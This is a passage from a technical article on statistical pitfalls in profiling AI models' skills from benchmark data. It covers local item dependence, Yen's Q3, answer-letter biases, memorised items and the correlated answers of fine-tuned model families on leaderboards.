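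Expert supervision also didn't ensure that every ability had enough items. Two of the 35, designing a procedure and carrying one out, have no items in the three benchmarks, and four others have between two and five among 2,599 items. The profiles still include a level for each of these abilities. Almost every mathematics problem seems to involve carrying out a procedure, so the labels probably omit a skill that nearly every item requires.

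## When a model's answers to different items are not independent

If a profile leaves out a skill that AI models differ in, answers to the items that require it stay correlated even after accounting for the listed skills. Many things other than skills can also cause such correlation, and the assumption of local independence rules it out whatever the cause.

Evaluators usually send each item as a separate prompt, so the AI model can't remember earlier questions. Local independence can still fail, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, because two items may be near-duplicates, share a passage or reward the same narrow trick. One task in their ProofGrid benchmark requires logical proofs, and many of its problems belong to families with the same hidden structure. An AI model that has the trick for one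 problem in a family tends to solve the others too, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou fitted separate IRT models to different families. The families mattered much less in another task, where AI models only had to check proof steps.

The evaluation procedure can also link items. Many benchmarks put a few solved examples before each question, and these can push an AI model towards certain answers on every item. Faulty grading can link items too. If a grading program rejected numbers written with a comma, all items with answers above 999 would be linked. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses unusual correlations to find such faults. Under the Rasch model, no two items can be negatively correlated, because higher ability makes success on both more likely. When experts reviewed the items flagged by this and similar checks, they found real flaws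 in up to 84% of them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can also flag a sound item that requires an unusual skill.

Memorised test items may be the most misleading source of dependence between answers. Suppose a web page with 50 benchmark questions and their answers ended up in the training data of some models. Those models would tend to get all 50 items right, whatever the items were about. Li and colleagues mention memorised items as a weakness of average scores and recommend ability estimates instead, but a memorised answer raises an ability estimate too.

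### How a link becomes a skill

Suppose 100 AI models answer four multiple-choice items, two about history and two about chemistry. Forty models know all the answers. The other sixty know none of them and always choose the same letter:

| AI models | History item, answer A | Chemistry item, answer A | History item, answer D | Chemistry item, answer D | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
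| Always choose A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Always choose D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Always choose B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A method that learns a Q-matrix from these responses would find two skills, one for the first two items and one for the last two. This Q-matrix fits the responses perfectly, and all four skill profiles occur. With a third item for each letter, it would also meet Gu and Xu's conditions for DINA, so it would be the only Q-matrix compatible with the responses. An identifiable Q-matrix can therefore still contain a false skill. The table would look the same if the first two items had leaked on one web page and the last two on another.

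### Yen's Q3

The standard check for this dependence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. Q3 is the correlation, across all test-takers, between two items' residuals, which are the differences between the actual scores and those predicted by a fitted IRT model.

In this example, six AI models answer two equally difficult items:

| AI model | Predicted probability | Answer to item 1 | Answer to item 2 | Residual, item 1 | Residual, item 2 | Product |
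|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The products add up to 0.86. Each item's squared residuals add up to 1.86, and the residuals average zero, so Q3 is 0.86/1.86, or 0.46. Most of this comes from the second AI model, a weak one that unexpectedly solved both items. With only six models, though, chance alone often produces a value this large.

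Researchers commonly treat a Q3 above 0.20 as a sign of dependence, but Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found published cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7, with little justification. In their simulations, the Q3 values that could arise by chance were smaller when there were more test-takers. They recommend setting the cut-off by simulating data that satisfy local independence and have the same numbers of items and test-takers as the real data. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for the criteria in grading rubrics, with a cut-off that 5% of pairs of criteria exceed when there is no dependence.

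Li and colleagues' results suggest little dependence between items. The mean Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011 on all five of their benchmarks. After they subtracted the mean, the share of item pairs with a Q3 above 0.20 ranged from 0.2% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K to 2.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether AI models repeat common falsehoods. The share was about 1% on HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of science questions. They attribute the dependence in these pairs to shared templates or topics and conclude that local independence holds reasonably well.

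The mean is weak evidence, however, because it would be close to zero even if many items were linked. Fitting the Rasch model sets each AI model's ability so that its residuals add up to zero, so positive correlations between some items must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors that used the statistic, reports that Yen put the expected Q3 under local independence at about −1/(n − 1) for n items. This is −0.11 for ten items but only −0.001 for the 839 items that Li and colleagues kept from ARC. They used a three-parameter model, for which the sum is only roughly zero, but the same reasoning applies.

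A cut-off of 0.20 also misses many real links between items in a data set this large. Li and colleagues fitted the ARC items to 3,747 AI models, and with that many models, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.016. A pair of items with a Q3 of 0.10 would be about six standard deviations from zero and still fall below the cut-off.

### Many weak links

Correlations too weak to notice in any one pair of items can still add up to a strong common dimension. If every pair among n items has a correlation of κ, their common dimension explains as much variance as 1 + (n − 1) × κ separate items. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, uses this formula to explain the effect.

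Suppose a benchmark has 800 items, half with the answer "Yes" and half with "No". The residuals correlate at 0.05 within each half and at −0.05 between the halves. The mean Q3 is almost exactly zero, and no pair comes near 0.20. But the dimension that separates the halves explains as much variance as 1 + 799 × 0.05, or about 41, items. If the answers were unrelated, the strongest dimension would be worth only about

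(1 + √(items / AI models))²

items, or about two for 800 items and 3,747 AI models. A factor analysis would easily find the Yes/No dimension, although every pair of items passed the usual check. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), a guide to comparing the difficulty of university courses, accordingly describes a low Q3 as necessary for local independence but not sufficient. The index that Hardy and colleagues used to search for linked items likewise tests one pair at a time.

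### A map of items sorted by answer

The Yes/No example is close to what Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found in real data. They took 1,348 AI models' answers to 5,761 BBH items from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their statistical model, the latent space item response model, extends the Rasch model by giving every AI model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map:

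log-odds of a right answer = ability + easiness − distance between AI model and item

If an AI model's ability and an item's easiness add up to 2, the AI model has a 0.82 chance of solving the item when they are 0.5 apart on the map, and a 0.27 chance when they are 3 apart. Items end up close together if the same AI models do unexpectedly well or badly on them. The axes have no meaning, because rotating the map leaves all distances unchanged.

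The map is based only on whether models answered each item correctly, yet many items on it are grouped by their correct answer. BBH's Navigation task, for example, split into the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes". To measure this, Luo and colleagues calculated how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer. On their scale, 0 is what random labels would give and 1 means all neighbours match. Yes/No items scored 0.96, True/False items 0.89, Valid/Invalid items 0.70 and items with letters as answers 0.37.

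The clearest case is Web of Lies, a task with 250 puzzles about who is telling the truth. Three AI models had these results:

| AI model | Right on 122 "Yes" items | Right on 128 "No" items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 | 122 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| calme | 111 | 118 | 229 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have almost the same total, close to what guessing would give. The leaderboard data record only whether each answer was right, but a model that always answered "Yes" would get exactly BgGPT's results. A Q-matrix learner could fit both models' results by assigning BgGPT a skill required by the items whose correct answer is "Yes", and Hebrew-Gemma a skill required by those whose correct answer is "No". Both would then look like specialists, even though calme is the only one of the three models whose answers suggest it can solve the puzzles.

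Some differences on the map are unrelated to which answer is correct. The 70-billion-parameter models OpenBuddy and Smaug differ by only seven right answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug is better at one kind of logical deduction. Items with different correct answers may also differ in content, so a "Yes" group could partly reflect what those questions require.

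#### Scoring labels or text

Luo and colleagues ran a separate test of how much the scoring method matters, using 18 open-weight models and 2,399 items from MuSR, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH. The evaluation program took the most probable candidate answer as the model's choice. The prompt stayed the same, but the candidates were either the option labels, such as "(B)", or the full text of the options.

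Scoring the labels increased the sorting by correct answer by 0.06 on the same scale, or by 0.09 with one very small model that was left out of the main comparison. Showing the labels but still scoring the text did not increase the sorting. So part of the pattern comes from the scoring, although labels are also shorter than the texts, which affects their probabilities.

A preference for certain labels does not fully explain the AI models' choices, however. When the researchers reassigned the labels without moving the options, the models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19% of the time. Because the options did not move, some of the 57% could be a preference for position.

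### Rankings without the answer effect

Luo and colleagues then added a nuisance term, meant to absorb something that isn't a skill. It gave each AI model a separate effect for each of the 41 correct answers in the data. An AI model with a positive effect for "Yes" does better on "Yes" items than the rest of the formula predicts. In a second version, the effect of an answer could also differ between tasks, which made 123 effects. The sorting of Yes/No items fell from 0.96 to 0.37 in the first version and 0.11 in the second.

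They also ranked the AI models with and without their average answer effect. The biggest changes they discuss are for Phi, a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B:

| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,253 | 3,239 |
| Average answer effect, in logits | +0.84 | −1.30 |
| Rank with the effect | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without it | 814 | 97 |
| Rank without it, second version | 615 | 229 |

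The two models' totals differ by only 14, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other was not. Across all 1,348 AI models, removing the effect changed a model's rank by a median of 61 places in the first version and 22 in the second.

These changes depend heavily on what counts as zero effect. Adding 1 to an AI model's ability and subtracting 1 from all its answer effects leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so Luo and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They made each AI model's effects average zero over the 41 answers. If they had made the effects average zero over the 5,761 items instead, the fit would be the same, but every AI model's average effect would be zero, and removing it would change no ranks.

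Their choice gives every answer equal weight, however rare it is. Of the 41 answers, 17 are numbers that occur only in a counting task with 250 items. This task makes up 4% of the items but gets 41% of the weight in the ability term. DeepSeek solved 61% of the counting items and Phi 39%, which probably explains part of the gap between their corrected ranks. In the second version, counting has only 14% of the weight, which may be one reason the ranks change less.

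A comparison by Luo and colleagues gives another reason for caution. The correction moved the ranking of 17 AI models further from the ranking produced by scoring text without labels, and the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Only one model moved closer to its text-scored rank, while nine moved further from it. If the correction had removed a distortion caused by scoring labels, the two rankings should have become more similar. They note that text scoring isn't necessarily the correct standard, but absorbing the answer effect was clearly not equivalent to changing the scoring method.

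The map still contained useful information after the correction. In a separate test with 100 AI models, adding the map to the answer effects for each task raised the predicted probability of the actual hidden answer by about 2% on average. This improvement could come from real skills or from links unrelated to the correct answer.

### Repeated answers from one AI model

Ali removed differences in skill by having the same AI model answer a set of questions 100 times, so its knowledge was the same on every pass. Some answers still vary because the model chooses words at random, but missing knowledge can't explain why it would get two questions right or wrong together across passes. Any such link must come from the evaluation procedure.

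In 12 runs on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Ali looked for dimensions stronger than unrelated answers would produce, using the formula above with passes in place of AI models. None of the 12 runs had one. In three other runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or the same five solved examples. Each of these runs had at least two dimensions above the limit. The table shows five of the 15 runs, counting only questions whose answers varied enough between passes:

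| Run on MMLU | Questions | Limit for unrelated answers | Strongest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, separate seeds | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared examples | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared examples | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |

With a shared seed, the program uses the same random numbers for every question in a pass. If those numbers favour the letter B, the model tends to get the questions whose answer is B right in that pass and the others wrong. The correct letter explained 73% of the variation in how strongly questions loaded on the strongest dimension. The problem didn't show up in the number of right answers per pass, because gains on some letters cancelled losses on others.

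Shared examples affected the two AI models differently. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters, so its questions again grouped by correct letter. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, but its answers were more alike in passes that shared an example.

Ali's test found no links in the 12 independent runs, but it could have missed small groups of linked questions. In simulations, it always detected a weak link across all 173 of Llama-3-8B's questions, but it detected a stronger link among just nine questions no more than a quarter of the time.

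### A dimension that depends on one AI model

Response matrices for profiling have a different AI model in each row, so Ali also tested 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. Some correlation between questions is expected, because strong models solve more of them. A single skill can also produce what looks like a second dimension, because questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly with each other, so Ali compared the results with data simulated from models with only one skill.

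The strongest dimension was overall skill, but the second was also stronger than one skill could explain. To identify it, Ali had the AI models answer every question four times, moving the options one letter along each time, so that a correct answer at B might move to C. The questions' loadings on the second dimension followed the letter of the correct answer, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and were nearly unrelated to their original loadings (−0.06 to 0.16). If the dimension reflected knowledge, each question should have kept its loading, because its content had not changed.

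Llama-3.2-1B caused much of this. It answered "A" 81% of the time, so it was accurate when the correct answer was A and worse than random guessing otherwise. Removing it reduced the strength of the second dimension from 49.9 to 35.0, which was within the range that one skill could produce. Removing any other single model left the strength between 47.1 and 52.4. Some weaker links remained without Llama-3.2-1B, including a grouping by letter in the third dimension.

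With 24 rows, one unusual AI model can therefore create what looks like a skill for the whole group. One such model would matter much less among thousands of unrelated models, but a preference that many models share could have the same effect, as BBH's Yes/No items suggest. Total scores are a poor way to detect a letter preference in Ali's data, because the correct answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so the preference barely changes expected accuracy.

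### Rotation, separate seeds and nuisance terms

Giving each sampled answer its own seed takes almost no effort and removes one source of dependence between items. Dependence caused by preferences for particular answer letters is harder to remove. Ali recommends rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the AI model chooses the right answer in all four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference then has at most a 1 in 256 chance of getting a question right. With this rule, the second dimension in the 24-model data was no longer stronger than one skill could explain.

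A combined test of the second, third and fourth dimensions still found slightly more structure than one skill predicts, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the one-skill model. The excess disappeared when Ali kept only one AI model from each group of close relatives, a problem the next section discusses. It also disappeared without Llama-3.2-1B, whose letter preference may affect answers it partly knows as well as its guesses.

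The result is not evidence that MMLU measures only one skill. In Ali's simulations, the test detected a second skill in over 90% of data sets when it was as strong as the first, but in only about a fifth when it was half as strong. The difference between STEM and non-STEM ability that Paquin and Jain found among 1,000 AI models would probably be far too small to detect with 24 models.

Rotation also has practical limits. It needs four times as many answers for questions with four options, and more for questions with more options. Options such as "both A and B" change meaning when the letters move, and Yes/No questions have no options to rotate. Requiring four correct replies also gives an AI model more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In Ali's data, only 1.3% of the replies could not be read as a single answer, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions. Rotation is also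 impossible with an archive such as the Open LLM Leaderboard, which contains answers to only one version of each question.

Nuisance terms can be added to a model of an existing response matrix, but the analyst must know which ones to include. An effect for each correct answer label, such as "Yes" or "No", doesn't account for shared passages or memorised items. It can also absorb real skill if, for example, the "No" items in a task take more reasoning than the "Yes" items. Christensen and colleagues mention a bifactor model as another way to include dependence. It can give each group of linked items its own factor, but it also can't show whether that factor is a skill.

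Near-duplicate items are easier to handle. The *Cookbook* merges two courses into one when their grades are too closely linked, and evaluators could do the same with questions that share a passage or template. Merging removes the link, but it also discards information if the items share a skill that no other items require, as a family of ProofGrid problems might.

Memorised items are harder to deal with. Rotating the answer options detects an AI model that memorised only the letter, because its answer becomes wrong when the options move. If the model memorised the text of the answer, it will choose the right option in every position, and the leaked items will still look as if they share a skill.

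## When the tested models are copies and relatives of one another

If an AI model has memorised leaked answers, the models built from it usually inherit them. People build new models by training an open model further on new data (fine-tuning), averaging the weights of two models (merging), or compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware. In each case the new model starts with what the original learned, including its mistakes, and gets its own row in a leaderboard's response matrix.

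Estimation normally treats each AI model as an independent draw from a population. This assumption concerns different models' answers to the same item, whereas local independence concerns one model's answers to different items. If a base model never learned a certain fact, twenty compressed copies of it will all miss the item that tests that fact. The response matrix then contains twenty failures that are hardly more informative than one.

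Related models are common. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) worked out the original base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Qwen2.5-14B had 332 entries, and the Qwen2.5 series as a whole had 796, or 17% of the leaderboard.

### How many independent models is a leaderboard worth?

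Suppose 4,000 AI models belong to 200 families of 20, and two members of the same family have scores on an item that correlate at 0.5. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (family size − 1) × within-family correlation

The design effect here is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 4,000 models carry about as much information as 4,000/10.5, or 381, independent ones. For an item that half the models solve, the standard error of the success rate is 2.6 percentage points instead of 0.8. Adding more fine-tunes of the same 200 bases would barely help, because the effective number of models cannot exceed 200/0.5 = 400.

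The same formula applies to related items. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, averages 45 questions per underlying rule, and a model's scores on questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.90. Its thousands of questions therefore provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

The figure of 381 applies when all families are the same size, the correlation is the same in every family, and different families are unrelated. Unequal family sizes lower it. If half of the 4,000 models came from ten families of 200 and the other half from 200 families of ten, a plain average over all models would be only as precise as an average over about 75 independent models.

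The formula is also meant for averages, such as an item's success rate, and does not apply directly to a Q-matrix. Relatives may give similar answers because they have the same skills. A diagnostic model accounts for that part of the similarity through their skill profiles, so this similarity does little harm to the estimates of guesses and slips. But it distorts the estimated share of each profile in the population, which then depends on which base models hobbyists like to fine-tune.

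Any correlation between related models' answers that remains after accounting for skills does affect the Q-matrix. In the earlier example from MATH, 100 AI models had one skill but lacked another, and 30 of them solved an item. Their answers were 37 times as likely if the item required the missing skill as if it did not. If those 100 models were five families of 20, and their answers still correlated at 0.5 within families, they would provide roughly as much evidence as ten independent models, and the ratio would fall from 37 to about 1.4.

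### How a family's quirk becomes a skill

Take two items that have nothing in common, each solved by half of a group of 60 unrelated AI models. A new base model happens to solve both, and its developer's customers then upload 39 copies that give exactly the same answers:

| AI models | Both right | Only item 1 right | Only item 2 right | Both wrong | Correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
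| 60 unrelated models | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.00 |
| With the base model | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.02 |
| With the base model and 39 copies | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0.29 |

Under a standard test that treats the 100 models as independent, a correlation this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but all the evidence for the correlation comes from one model.

Across the whole benchmark, any two items that the base model solved now correlate at 0.29, as do any two that it failed, while a solved item and a failed one correlate at −0.29. In a benchmark of 500 such items, this pattern forms a dimension that explains as much variance as about 144 items. If the answers from 100 models were unrelated, the strongest dimension would explain as much as about ten. A Q-matrix learner could describe the pattern with one skill that the copies have and another that they lack, although neither skill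 exists.

Real fine-tunes change some of their parent's answers, so the effect is usually weaker. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), for example, fine-tuning a small model in 20 ways reduced its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 63% to between 14% and 41%. Relatives can therefore differ a lot in ability on one benchmark and still share odd answers on another.

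### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different AI models' mistakes are. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, mostly with ten options, and from HELM, with four. The last three rows of the table show how much each factor adds to the agreement when the other measured factors stay the same:

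| | Open LLM Leaderboard | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Average agreement | 42% | 60% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

In a third data set, 20 AI models rated how well the résumé matched the job in 1,800 résumé–job pairs. Their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated, and the correlation was stronger among the models that agreed best with humans. The effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

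A shared architecture doesn't prove that two models are related. Jin and colleagues point out that many developers use the Llama architecture without Llama's weights. The leaderboard sample understates the number of close relatives, because Kim and colleagues kept at most five models from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models. They did this to stop one person's uploads from dominating.

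The effect of accuracy matters most for profiling strong models. On HELM, it is much larger than the effect of a shared developer, so choosing one model per company wouldn't make the rows independent. However, some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from how the models were made. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and some answers marked wrong are right because the answer key is faulty. Items with faulty keys make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors.

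These measurements don't translate directly into correlations in a response matrix, which doesn't record which wrong answer a model chose. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, models with the same developer or architecture also agreed more often across all questions, by 5 percentage points for a shared developer and 6 for a shared architecture.

#### Text similarity and common failures

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options and asked whether a model's ordinary writing reveals which other models it will fail with. They had 38 AI models write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much two responses have in common by compressing them:

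distance = (size compressed together − smaller separate size) / larger separate size

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Texts that share more patterns compress better together, so the distance between them is smaller. Because the distance also depends on which characters the texts contain, they shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances did not predict.

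The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They compared this with the rate expected from the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched on each question.

Models that wrote less alike failed together less often. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.22 after accounting for the models' accuracy and the similarity of their responses' meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but distinguishable from zero on only four. The result also depends on correcting the distance by shuffling, since the uncorrected distance gave a slightly positive correlation. Even the pairs with the least similar writing shared more failures than expected by chance, scoring 0.086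 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs.

Having many pairs doesn't solve the problem of having few models. The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them. If every pair's value is the sum of an effect for each model and an effect specific to the pair, the variance of the average is

4 × model variance / number of models + pair variance / number of pairs

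With both variances equal to 1, the first term is 0.105 and the second is 0.001. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated their intervals by resampling models instead of pairs. Kim and colleagues treated 60,726 pairs from 349 models as separate observations, so their published standard errors are probably too low, which matters mainly for their small effects.

### The base model as a common cause

A base model affects all the scores of the models built from it. If one base is better than another at both mathematics and following instructions, its fine-tunes will tend to be better at both, even if training in one skill doesn't improve the other. Jin and colleagues therefore looked for structure within each base model's group of descendants before comparing the groups.

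Across the whole leaderboard, three dimensions explained about 97% of the variance in the six benchmark scores. Jin and colleagues then repeated the analysis separately for the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. The descendants of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same three dimensions. Those of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B varied along different ones, which the analysis of the whole leaderboard did not show.

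Mixing models with different bases can also make groups look alike when they aren't. Jin and colleagues sorted the AI models by size and amount of training data, and three of the four groups appeared to have nearly the same dimensions. When they separated the models in those groups by base, the dimensions were very different.

Scores from related models also help predict one another. Jin and colleagues took models based on Qwen2.5-14B, hid half of their scores on three benchmarks, and predicted them from the rest. For 19 of the 20 possible choices of benchmarks, the average error was smaller using only these relatives than using the whole leaderboard, which has far more rows. When the IFEval, BBH and GPQA scores were known, the error fell from 12.4 to 7.0.

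#### A hierarchy of three capabilities

Jin and colleagues then proposed a causal structure in which the base model influences three hidden capabilities, which influence one another in a fixed order. They first look for three independent sources of variation among each base's descendants. They then search for one set of capabilities that can produce the benchmark scores for every base, though the strength of the links between capabilities may differ from base to base. They try every possible order of the capabilities and keep the one that leaves the sources closest to independent.

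For four of the five similar bases, the method found general ability first, then instruction following, then mathematics. Qwen2-7B fitted less well. The evidence that better instruction following improves mathematics is mixed. As a test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4:

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
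|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Mathematics scores improved only in the Qwen models, by just a few points. Because the training used IFEval's own prompts, the higher IFEval scores may overstate the general improvement in instruction following. The leaderboard's other instruction-tuned versions of these bases, excluding those specialised in mathematics, scored higher on MATH on average, but their training may still have included some mathematics.

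The order also depends on which families the analysis includes. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller bases with 65 and 94 descendants, the first capability changed from general ability to a trade-off between general reasoning and the two specialised skills, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

#### What adjusting for lineage removes

Subtracting each family's average is a simple way to adjust for lineage, but it can reverse the apparent relationship between two skills. Suppose six AI models from two families have these scores:

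| AI model | Chemistry | Law | Chemistry, family average removed | Law, family average removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family P, model 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Family P, model 2 | 72 | 68 | +2 | −2 |
| Family P, model 3 | 68 | 72 | −2 | +2 |
| Family Q, model 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Family Q, model 2 | 42 | 38 | +2 | −2 |
| Family Q, model 3 | 38 | 42 | −2 | +2 |

The correlation between chemistry and law is 0.98 before the adjustment, mostly because the two base models differ. After the adjustment it is −1, which reflects what fine-tuning changed.

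The response matrix looks the same whether family P is better because test questions leaked into its training data or because its developer trained it on more chemistry and law. In the first case the adjustment removes an error, but in the second it removes a real difference in knowledge that someone choosing a base model wants to know about.

Knowledge is especially likely to disappear this way, because a model acquires most of it before fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning raised IFEval scores by about 14 points on average but lowered BBH scores by only 1 point and MMLU-Pro scores by 4. They warn that these may not be causal effects, since people choose which base models to fine-tune for which purpose. Some of the general variation that remains within a family may come from botched training. When Jin and colleagues removed fine-tunes that scored worse than their base,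 the remaining models varied much less on BBH and MMLU-Pro, and the causal structure fitted less well.

### Too few frontier models

Learning a Q-matrix from responses alone takes at least hundreds of varied test-takers. Gu and Xu simulated 1,000 or more, and Liu and colleagues simulated at least 500 even though they started with a mostly correct draft Q-matrix. Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable at a given time. If six companies each had five such models, and the correlation between models from the same company was 0.5, the 30 models would provide only as much information as ten independent ones. Running one model with several reasoning settings adds rows to the data, but those rows are also closely related.

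Frontier models also fail too rarely on older benchmarks to reveal much about the items. If each of 30 unrelated models has a 95% chance of solving an item, there is a 55% chance that at most one of them fails. With so few failures, we can't tell which other items share that item's requirements. Tieman and Markou had this problem with AIME, a mathematics competition. For each pair of models, they needed at least 30 questions that at least one of the two had answered incorrectly, but 141 of the 703 pairs had fewer than that among the 90 AIME questions.

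Harder items produce more failures, but they don't increase the number of models tested. On *DiagnosticIQ*, which tested 30 models, the three frontier models Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored within one point of each other. When the analysis counted each rule only once, even their total scores were statistically indistinguishable, and their skill profiles would be even harder to tell apart.

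Jin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the alternative of learning the Q-matrix from thousands of older open models and using it to profile the new ones. They fitted a formula linking general ability to benchmark scores among descendants of four base models, then applied it to descendants of other base models. It explained 89% of the variance among models based on Qwen2.5-3B and 71% among those based on Mistral-7B. For models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, it did slightly worse than predicting the average.

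The dimensions also differed clearly between models uploaded in 2022–2023 and those uploaded in 2024–2025, but were nearly the same within each period. Jin and colleagues cite a study arguing that developers trained on benchmark-like tasks more often after November 2023. The mix of base models also changed, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the same kind of model had come to use different skills.

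An item's requirements can also depend on how a model solves it, as they did for Tatsuoka's students. An older model that has to choose an option immediately may need to remember a formula, while a newer one that reasons at length can derive it. The older models' Q-matrix would then list a requirement that doesn't apply to the newer model. The matrix may carry over better for items that every model solves the same way, but the leaderboard's results don't show which items those are.

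### Resampling, weighting and family effects

The most direct way to check whether a dimension depends on one family is to resample whole families. The analyst draws families at random with replacement, includes all members of each family drawn, refits the statistical model and repeats this several hundred times. In the example with 40 identical models, about 36% of these samples would leave out the copied family, and the false dimension would disappear from them. If the analyst resampled single models instead, each sample would contain about 40 copies, and the false dimension would look stable. Removing a random 30% of models, as Maimon and colleagues did, has the same weakness when families are large. But a dimension that disappears when one family is left out could still be a real skill that only that family has.

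Resampling items doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from which models were tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, resampling items while keeping the same 20 variants gave an interval that suggested the difference in two variants' number of training steps was related to how strongly their answers correlated. A test that shuffled the training settings among the variants gave no evidence of a relationship (p = 0.57).

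Keeping one AI model per family, as Ali did in one check, removes most of the dependence but discards information. In the first example, it reduces the 4,000 models to 200 independent ones, although the full set carried as much information as 381 independent models. Since the result may depend on which model is kept from each family, the analyst should repeat the selection several times.

Giving every family the same total weight keeps more of the data. In the example with ten very large families and 200 small ones, it raises the effective number of models from 75 to about 383. It also prevents the most popular base models from determining the estimated population of skill profiles, but it doesn't remove a quirk that many families share.

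Family effects can be part of the statistical model itself:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty + family's effect on the item

A single effect per family would only shift its members' overall ability, so the analyst needs a separate effect for each family on each item to account for a quirk. With 200 families and 1,000 items, there are 200,000 effects, which the analyst can estimate only by pulling them towards zero. These effects can also absorb a real skill that a whole family shares, just as subtracting family averages does. Hardy and colleagues traced part of the variance on the Open LLM Leaderboard to whoever submitted each model, so an analyst using that data could add an effect for the submitter too.

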